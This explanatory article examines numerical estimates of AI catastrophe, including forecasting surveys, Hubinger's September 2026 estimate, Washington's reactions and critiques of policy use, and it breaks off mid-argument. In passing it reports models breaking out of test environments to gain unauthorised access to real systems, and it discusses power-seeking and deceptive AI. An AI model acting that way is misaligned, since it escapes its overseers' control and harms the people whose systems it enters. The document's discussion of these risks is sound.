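# Why policymakers resist numerical probabilities of AI catastrophe

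## What a probability of AI catastrophe means

A probability of AI catastrophe is a numerical estimate, such as 10 percent, of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause enormous harm. AI researchers, company executives and forecasters publish such estimates, but most governments neither use nor endorse them. One person's estimate is informally called their p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term refers to an existential catastrophe, which people define differently. Some mean extinction, according to Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. For a long time only a small group of specialists used the term, but in October 2026 Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called it "suddenly mainstream". A few weeks earlier, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the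 AI company Anthropic, had publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

People can believe a risk is real and still decline to put a number on it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A researcher or an official can hold that view without having a percentage in mind. Long before AI, intelligence services, doctors, insurers and nuclear regulators had to decide whether to state grave risks in numbers, and they came to different answers.

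### Frequencies and degrees of belief

Some probabilities come from counting. An insurer estimating a driver's chance of crashing next year looks at how often similar drivers crashed. If 50 in every 1,000 did, the estimate is 5 percent. The group of similar drivers is called the reference class, and the insurer has to choose whether it includes, for example, everyone who drives in the same city or only people of the same age with the same type of car. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which uses this example, suggests that the choice might change the estimate by about 20 percent and that insurers can tolerate this.

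Other probabilities express a degree of belief. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, so a forecaster who gave Greece a 20 percent chance of leaving was stating a subjective probability. Past events could still inform it. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades studying forecasters, pointed out that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Each class has its own frequency, and the forecaster has to judge which one fits best. For AI catastrophe, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but these classes resemble the event much less closely.

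Subjective probabilities can still be tested if a forecaster makes enough of them. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about one in five of the events they give a 20 percent chance happen. A common way to grade forecasters is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A 20 percent forecast gets a penalty of 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This is smallest when q equals p, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe. But scoring requires a known outcome. A forecast about the year 2100 can't be scored for decades, and no one could score a forecast of human extinction if the extinction happened.

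A probability can also combine randomness with ignorance, which *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates with a die. A player has seen only three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank, and has to give the chance of rolling a star. The roll is random, but the markings on the other three faces are fixed and the player doesn't know them. The chance ranges from 1 in 6, if all three are blank, to 4 in 6, if all three have stars. A player who assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones will answer 1 in 3. Seeing the hidden faces would remove the ignorance, but the roll would still be random.

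Lohn's view is that ignorance dominates in the case of AI, since there is no run of past catastrophes to count and nobody knows how future systems will behave or how societies will respond. Two people can then say "10 percent" and be in very different positions, one with solid evidence that the chance is low and the other with hardly any evidence either way. The usual word for this difference is confidence, and a bare percentage does not convey it. (Lohn would add separate measures of belief and plausibility.)

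### Outcome, deadline and assumptions

People can't agree or disagree with the statement "there is a 10 percent chance of AI catastrophe" until they know how bad an event must be to count as a catastrophe, by when it must happen, and what governments and companies do in the meantime.

The probability of an AI catastrophe depends on the outcome, the deadline and the pace of AI progress being considered, so people who cite very different numbers may be citing the same panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, conducted in May and June 2026. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-range political and economic questions. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100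 billion in damage. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, the expert median for 2050 was 1 percent if progress is slow, meaning that AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. It was 5 percent if progress is rapid, meaning that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. For the same catastrophe, the expert median was 0.08 percent by 2030 with slow progress and 10 percent by 2100 with rapid progress.

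Those scenarios specify how fast the technology advances but not how society responds. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity, so their low figures already assume government action. A minister who did nothing because of such a figure would remove one of the reasons it was low.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by asking experts for two sets of estimates, one assuming business as usual, with no new measures against AI risks, and one assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" by governments and organisations. The team, led from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's answers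 and can then revise their own. The estimates covered 24 risks over the five years to late 2030, and each expert rated only the risks within their expertise.

For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, cyberattack or weapons design, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome was 21.5 percent under business as usual and 12 percent with pragmatic efforts. For competition between developers, the figures were 16.6 and 7 percent. Eighteen of the 24 risks averaged 10 percent or more under business as usual, and none averaged below 5 percent even with pragmatic efforts. The description of those efforts was deliberately brief, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

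These numbers are easy to misread. "Catastrophic" meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the headline result as a one-in-five chance that within five years AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions", although a purely financial loss would have met the definition. Readers also can't add up the probabilities of the 18 risks to get the chance that at least one occurs, because the risks overlap, and the experts never estimated that chance. Saeri and colleagues describe the averages as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

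Other surveys define catastrophe differently. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 40 percent of the national security professionals who responded saw at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause 10 million or more deaths by 2050. A 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences included a question that had no date but assumed that AI comes to outperform humans at every task. On that assumption, 38 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

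### Disagreement about the same question

Differences between the questions explain only part of the spread in estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts on the same questions with the same deadlines. From June to October they worked alone and then in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts, and the organisers gave prizes for good arguments. Nobody could check the long-range forecasts, so the organisers graded them by reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted the other participants' forecasts and the best predictors scored highest.

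The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, as Rose Hadshar reported in an account written with the institute. The expert figure is the middle answer of 29 people. The two groups were also far apart on the lesser catastrophe, the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, for which there are now figures from 2022 and 2026:

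| Median probability that AI kills more than 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 2022 figures come from a different panel and are not conditional on any pace of progress, so the rows do not show how opinion changed over time. Different thresholds for catastrophe help explain why the 2022 experts gave a probability of 0.35 percent by 2030, while the Delphi panel gave 21.5 percent to a single risk over nearly the same period. The 2022 threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, while the Delphi threshold was 1 million deaths or a large enough financial loss.

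Some of the gap between the 2022 groups came from different expectations about how soon powerful AI would arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI could fully substitute for human labour. The superforecasters who responded raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent, which was still six times as high. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

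The institute tried again in the spring of 2023, this time with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned participants, all specialists. It defines "existential catastrophe" as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world population below 1 million or annual world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of AI causing this by 2100 at 0.10 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 percent. After eight weeks of reading, arguing and forecasting, the medians were 0.12 and 20 percent. The organisers picked people from the two ends of the debate, so the 250-fold gap at the start measures the distance between two camps and is weak evidence of how many experts belong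 to either.

Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably did not cause their disagreement. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields. They disagreed mostly about how soon the consequences would follow. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups nearly agreed on the risk over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 percent probability, and the concerned group 40 percent, to a cluster of very bad outcomes that included extinction, a halving of the population and a steep fall in well-being.

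The sceptics also took the risk seriously. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity would die.

A track record might show whose forecasts to trust. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers graded 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July 2025. That result favours the experts on AI progress, and defenders of the higher risk figures can fairly cite it. But across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and the people with the best short-range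 scores did not share a particular view on long-range risk. More questions resolve in 2030.

### Estimates by individuals

The best-known estimates come from individuals, and they differ in both the probability and the outcome they describe. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited living scientists, said in 2023 that there was a 20 percent chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has given a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which need not mean extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that AI destroys humanity's long-term potential by 2120 at 10 percent. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99 percent. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, calls any figure a wild guess and says doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

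Familiarity with the arguments may explain some of this. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried. The arguments may persuade people who study them, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them. The finding fits both explanations equally well.

Few of these figures come with an explanation of how they were reached. An exception is the estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who broke the question into steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. He gave a 65 percent chance that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems capable of pursuing power, and an 80 percent chance that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. He gave a 40 percent chance that systems that never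 seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive enough to deploy. He then gave a 65 percent chance that some deployed systems will seek power and cause damage on the order of $1 trillion. Multiplying these gives about a 14 percent chance that all four happen by 2070. Carlsmith's figure for an existential catastrophe by the same date was 5 percent. Critics can identify which steps they disagree with, though the probability given to each step is itself subjective.

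*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes an estimate of about 50 percent to Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. Scribner reports that in August 2026 Hinton told CNN the number was between 10 and 20 percent, and said that people who offer such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling."

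## Washington and the 10 percent estimate of September 2026

Evan Hubinger gave his figure in reply to a warning that contained no percentage. On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" and that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade."

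Coxon's argument was largely about competition. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on them, though not fake. He said that researchers who could see the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone. He wrote that the remedy might require "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" (thread quoted in *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo, 2026).

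Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the research on making AI systems act as people intend. He replied less than an hour and a half later that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His next sentence was "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduces the post, which does not explain how he arrived at the number.

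City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Hubinger also stressed that the risk from current models was low. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build increasingly capable successors, and about the superintelligence that might result. His figure therefore depends on both the probability that someone builds such a system within ten years and the probability that the system then kills everyone. The post gave no separate estimate for either.

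Some insiders who shared his alarm could not give a probability. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote, "I don't know what my probabilities are on literal extinction," and in the same post called the pace of progress "frankly terrifying".

Within days Coxon's first post had passed 150 million views, and Hubinger's reply had 40 million. A 2024 post by Jan Leike, who had resigned from OpenAI over safety, reached 6 million. paddo attributes the difference to the replies, in which people who still worked at the companies now agreed publicly and one of them added a probability. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, points instead to the Wall Street Journal story that Coxon had arranged before posting, and to the public's existing unease about AI. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that summer that their models had broken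 out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. With so much happening at once, it is hard to say how much of the alarm came from the percentage.

The estimate also changed as people repeated it. The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* merged Hubinger's two sentences into one. Taken literally, it gives the chance that AI will be able to kill everyone, not the chance that it will. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped the "more than" and added the condition "without proper safeguards". paddo's summary replaced "the next decade" with "this decade", which moves the deadline from 2036 to about 2030.

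### Responses in Washington

In the remarks reporters recorded over the following days, officials talked about whether the danger was real and what to do about it. None argued that 10 percent was too high or too low, and several were responding more to Coxon's thread than to Hubinger's number.

President Trump rejected both the risk of human extinction from AI and a slowdown in its development. When reporters asked on 10 September whether he had concerns about extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any." *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was concerned about losing the AI race, in which he put the American lead over China at about a year. Two days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that favoured pacing AI development but not halting it. Trump responded on 13 September that "negative forces" were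 "bringing up things that won't happen", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Trump Slams Artificial Intelligence Critics As 'Negative Forces'* (2026). When reporters asked about a slowdown, he said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The News International's *Trump says 'very negative forces' are fueling growing concerns over AI* (2026).

"Things that won't happen" is a forecast, and a more confident one than that of the sceptics in the 2023 study of disagreement on AI risk, whose median estimate was about 1 in 1,000 by 2100. *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* (Hagstrom, 2026) reports that Trump also said AI would bring "more good than bad". That is a weaker claim, since a technology can do more good than harm and still carry some risk of disaster.

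Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, told a conference in Washington that it was easy to get caught up in this sort of "doom loop". He dismissed Coxon's message as a collection of fears in one well-written tweet. But he also said that the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government could mitigate the potential harms, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. At the time, the Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of the company's models, and Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had already moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic.

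David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, wrote that Anthropic's planned share sale must be paused until someone could investigate the whistleblower's claims. He did not reject the risk or the 10 percent estimate. An investigator could examine how Anthropic handles safety, or whether its executives say one thing in private and another in public, as Coxon alleged. It is much less clear how an investigator would check a personal estimate of 10 percent. Anthropic still filed to go public on 26 October, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026).

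Several members of Congress took the risk seriously without adopting the number. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate committee that oversees the Commerce Department, called it "scary as hell". BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reports that he pointed on television to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks". Senator Bernie Sanders said the people building the technology "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". He considered that admission reason enough to act, and announced that he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Lori Trahan cited the resignations and the models that had broken out of their labs.

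Others were more cautious about policy. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent lawmaking. He did not doubt the risk, since he and the Democrat Ted Lieu already had a bill that would require developers to build a human-operated "kill switch" into AI systems. House Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres and gave no sign of wider AI regulation. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess and the midterm elections, and many Democrats talked about AI as a task for 2027. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) is the source for these details.

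Solender also reports the remark that comes closest to an objection to forecasts in general. A Democrat who was the ranking member of a committee (its senior member from the minority party) said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The lawmaker said that people who had come to them with "extreme predictions like that" had usually undermined their own credibility. The remark is poor evidence that percentages in particular put lawmakers off, because it comes from one anonymous person and concerns Coxon's prediction, which had a deadline but no probability.

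The same ranking member nevertheless supported one of that week's main proposals, a select committee on AI, reasoning that it would be a waste to have their own staff learn about AI at length when the committee could "do that work for me." Senator Ruben Gallego had called for a select committee publicly, and Lieu had suggested it privately to Democratic leaders. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had not decided whether to pursue it, and some members worried that it would take work away from existing committees.

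An earlier exchange in the House shows the same separation between fear and policy. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a roundtable on AI that a subcommittee held in April 2026. Representative Eli Crane, a Republican, asked the panel whether the country "might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," and then urged the government to fund AI safety research seriously. Neither the question nor the answer included a probability, and Atkinson supported a policy to reduce the risk despite doubting it.

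In Britain, the politician Darren Jones explicitly separated the case for government action from the question of how large the risk was. In a letter to the prime minister and the heads of the UN and the OECD, he wrote that opinions ranged from fears of "the end of humanity" to accusations of "marketing hype". He continued, "Either way, governments must now step in." He wanted a multinational treaty on the development of superintelligence.

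People who agreed about the danger still disagreed about what to do. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Forlini (2026), an AI reporter at Fortune, complained that Coxon had not told people what they were supposed to do.

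Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, later in September. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill had not become law by the end of November. That month, Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. Hubinger had worried about recursive self-improvement, and legislators can ban it without deciding how likely it is to end in extinction.

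### Objections to the figure

Most criticism of the number itself came from engineers and researchers outside government. Intelligence agencies, doctors, insurers and nuclear regulators have faced similar objections.

One objection to the 10 percent estimate is that it isn't based on any method. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that when Anthropic's head of alignment science says "10%", most people assume it is an expert estimate based on evidence. In the COVID debates, epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms. People who forecast extinction from AI have nothing comparable. Gold, a software engineer who builds AI infrastructure, accepts that AI poses serious risks and that subjective probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs. But he objects to publishing them, and thinks researchers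 should explain how things could go wrong without giving a percentage. That would avoid false precision, but listeners would have to guess whether the speaker means a 1 in 10 chance or a 1 in 10,000 chance.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes a related complaint about definitions. One standard way to analyse a risk is R = H × E × V, where H is the probability of the hazard, E is the value of what is exposed to it, and V is how vulnerable that is. For a flood, H would be the chance of high water, E the value of the houses, and V the share of that value that the water would destroy. In the AI debate the hazard is just "AI", which Benthall considers too vague for a claim about extinction. The phrase in his title comes from Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, and Benthall asks what could be similarly bad. Hubinger's "kill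 all humans" is at least a definite outcome, but it is still unclear whether he thinks that dangerous systems are likely to appear or that people would have little defence against them. Those two problems require different policies.

Officials also have to decide whom to believe. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent risk of extinction was "not unreasonable". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously, said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone. Lambert thinks complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he worries about AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure and biological risks. He expects recursive self-improvement to bring much smaller gains than many insiders believe, because people and organisations will remain bottlenecks and AI will stay weak in some kinds of reasoning. He concedes that many of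 those insiders have predicted AI's progress better than he has.

One person's estimate can depend on who is asking. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton as saying that if he were advising governments, he would give a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. In April 2024 he had put the chance at "more than 50%", without a deadline.

Critics also question the speakers' motives. Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, and some people took Hubinger's post for fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The theory is that a product powerful enough to end humanity must be worth a lot of money. This theory fits Coxon badly, since he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. Sacks's demand also shows that such a warning can threaten a share sale.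 Lambert thinks Coxon was sincere but suspects a different bias. He describes people at the leading companies as working with "a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. If he is right, the estimates would be unreliable even without the financial interest.

Listeners may also hear the number differently from how the speaker means it. Axios explains that inside an AI company, a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented. People outside compare it with the risks they accept from planes, drugs and nuclear reactors, where almost nobody would tolerate 10 percent. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Aviation regulators base their numbers on accident records and test results, and Hubinger had neither. But people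 who hear his estimate as an alarm understand him correctly, since he was agreeing with a colleague who had resigned in protest.

Finally, officials can expect blame whichever way they decide. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 percent. If a government slows AI down, extinction probably won't happen, but it probably wouldn't have happened anyway, so the government can't prove that the slowdown prevented it. Critics can still point to the harm the slowdown did, which for Trump would be losing the race with China. A government that does nothing will probably avoid extinction too, but if a smaller disaster happens, its opponents can cite the warning and ask why nobody acted. Democrats were already making a version of this case in September, when Representative Joe Morelle said that Republicans "should be ashamed that they did absolutely nothing the last four years."

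## The argument against using these estimates in policy

Gold's complaint that the 10 percent estimate had no method behind it was a shorter version of an argument made in 2024 by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argued that no existing estimate of the chance of extinction from AI is good enough to guide a government. Narayanan and Kapoor object to public policy that relies on such forecasts, though they don't mind researchers or companies making them and agree that people can assign probabilities to unique events.

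Their argument starts from the political premise that a government must justify costly measures to the people who bear the cost. They say nobody can provide that justification. A forecaster could defend a probability with past cases, a theory or a record of good forecasts, but in their view each of these fails for AI extinction.

### The duty to explain

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an official who acts on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public, and that the explanation has to come from the forecaster. People can refuse a bet on the Kentucky Derby, so whoever offers the odds doesn't have to explain them, but citizens can't refuse a law. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a restriction on open models, which are AI systems that anyone can download and modify. People who benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a risk that many of them consider speculative.

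The argument rests on the principle that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that this principle would invalidate a large share of existing law. He points to climate change, pandemics and genetic modification, where policymakers acted on risks they could only estimate or guess. He concedes that the uncertainty about AI is greater.

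Tokson is right about the principle as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, since almost every regulation rests on some belief that a reasonable person disputes. But his reply does not refute a weaker principle, that the heavier a measure's burden, and the more unevenly it falls, the better the evidence for the measure should be. Narayanan and Kapoor came close to this version in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but want a stronger justification for it than for a response to harm that has already happened. They want an even stronger one for measures that burden people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and for measures that bypass normal lawmaking, such as emergency declarations. On this view, a poorly supported estimate of 10 percent might justify making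 companies report accidents but not justify a ban.

### Past cases and theories

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of the reference classes forecasters have tried for AI extinction helps to predict whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

Even plentiful data can be of little use for estimating the probability of extinction. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, whose death tolls follow a regular trend. Extending the trend to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the trend holds over a thousandfold range of death tolls, and would have to be extended by a further factor of about ten million to reach the size of humanity. If it curved down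 very slightly, the estimate would be at least a thousand times lower. No such dataset exists for AI, and a count of deaths so far would describe current systems, not the future ones that people worry about.

A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them how often large ones happen. Researchers can use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Together these give a probability for a catastrophe that nobody has seen. Narayanan and Kapoor say this works only because an asteroid impact is a purely physical process. The nearest equivalents for AI rest on assumptions such as that human-level AI will need about as many computations as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain,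 and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of such an AI.

Tokson replies that extinction by AI can be broken into parts that each have precedents. Computers already beat people at chess and Go. Some AI systems have behaved in ways their developers didn't intend, including one that was supposed to sort data quickly and deleted all of it. Humans have driven the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. A forecaster can use such cases to estimate the probability of each part, then multiply the probabilities, much as Joe Carlsmith did.

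The precedents are a good answer to the claim that history is no guide at all, but they don't produce a reliable number. They show that each step is possible, while the calculation requires the probability of each step for systems far more capable than today's, after their developers have tried to prevent it. Errors also multiply, so a forecaster who doubles the true probability at each of four steps ends up with an estimate 16 times too high.

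The error can also make an estimate too low. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50 percent chance of surviving each. According to titotal, Silver probably overlooked the correlation between the stages. A candidate who survives the early stages has shown a strength that also helps in the later ones.

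### Judgment without a method

Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only offer a subjective probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor call a guess. They looked at the reasons participants gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament and found ordinary speculation, such as that an AI might talk the operators of critical systems into handing over control, or might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 percent.

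The wording of a question can change the answers much more than that. In a survey cited by titotal, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2 percent. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. titotal blames anchoring, the tendency of people who are unsure to stay close to the first number that comes to mind. At least one of these medians must be wildly wrong. The respondents were members of the public, so experts' answers may shift less when the question changes.

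Defenders of forecasting reply that officials who refuse to give a number still make a judgment about the risk. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that does $10 trillion in damage. The expected benefit exceeds the cost if the chance of disaster is above 0.2 percent. A government that weighs costs and benefits in this way and rejects the rule is treating the chance as lower than 0.2 percent, even if no official mentions a figure.

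Narayanan and Kapoor make judgments of this kind themselves. Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, had called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. They remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which puts their own limit for a techno-optimist near 0.015 percent. They also wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast about the same poorly understood subject. Their wider view of AI depends on other forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of them, including the prediction that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy.

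So the reply about implicit judgments still holds, but it proves less than it may seem to. Rejecting the rule shows at most that officials put the risk below some level, and they may have rejected it because they doubted that it would halve the risk. The effect of a rule is as hard to estimate as the risk itself. Companies already try to make their products controllable, so nobody can observe AI development without any safety work. An official who says "0.1 percent" doesn't necessarily know more than one who says "unlikely", but the number lets other people see what the official assumed and argue with it.

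Numbers also help people find out where they disagree. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a worried colleague puts it at 10 percent. The sceptic gives a 5 percent chance that an AI-driven attack will black out a national power grid by 2030, and would raise the catastrophe estimate to 1 percent if it happened. The colleague gives the attack a 60 percent chance and would raise the estimate to 12 percent. To be consistent, the colleague must also lower it to 7 percent if no attack happens by 2030, because 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 7 = 10. Both have now made a forecast that events will test and said in advance how they would change their minds, which they would not have done by calling the risk "remote" and "serious".

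Other people can then hold forecasters to account, at least over short periods. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the combined forecast gave a 34 percent chance in mid-December 2021 that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. It jumped to 70 percent on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. One success is weak evidence of good calibration, but anyone could follow the forecast and check it against what happened.

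Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, as long as the outcome is clear and matters in practice. They cite a Metaculus question on whether "human-machine intelligence parity" would arrive before 2040, which defined parity by performance in graduate exams. They agreed with the forecasters' 96 percent estimate but thought the definition, though clear, was too watered down to mean much for policy. The case for using numbers to locate disagreement therefore holds up well, but it supports a set of linked forecasts with reasons attached, not a lone p(doom) given without reasons.

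### A forecaster who never goes below 1 percent

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still point to a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill may not transfer between subjects. An excellent record of predicting elections, for example, would be no reason to believe someone who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. They also use a thought experiment to argue that a track record can't be used to tell whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks.

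Two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so G gives 1 percent to an event whose true chance is one in a million. F is the better forecaster. How many forecasts would it take for F to have a 95 percent chance of getting the better score?

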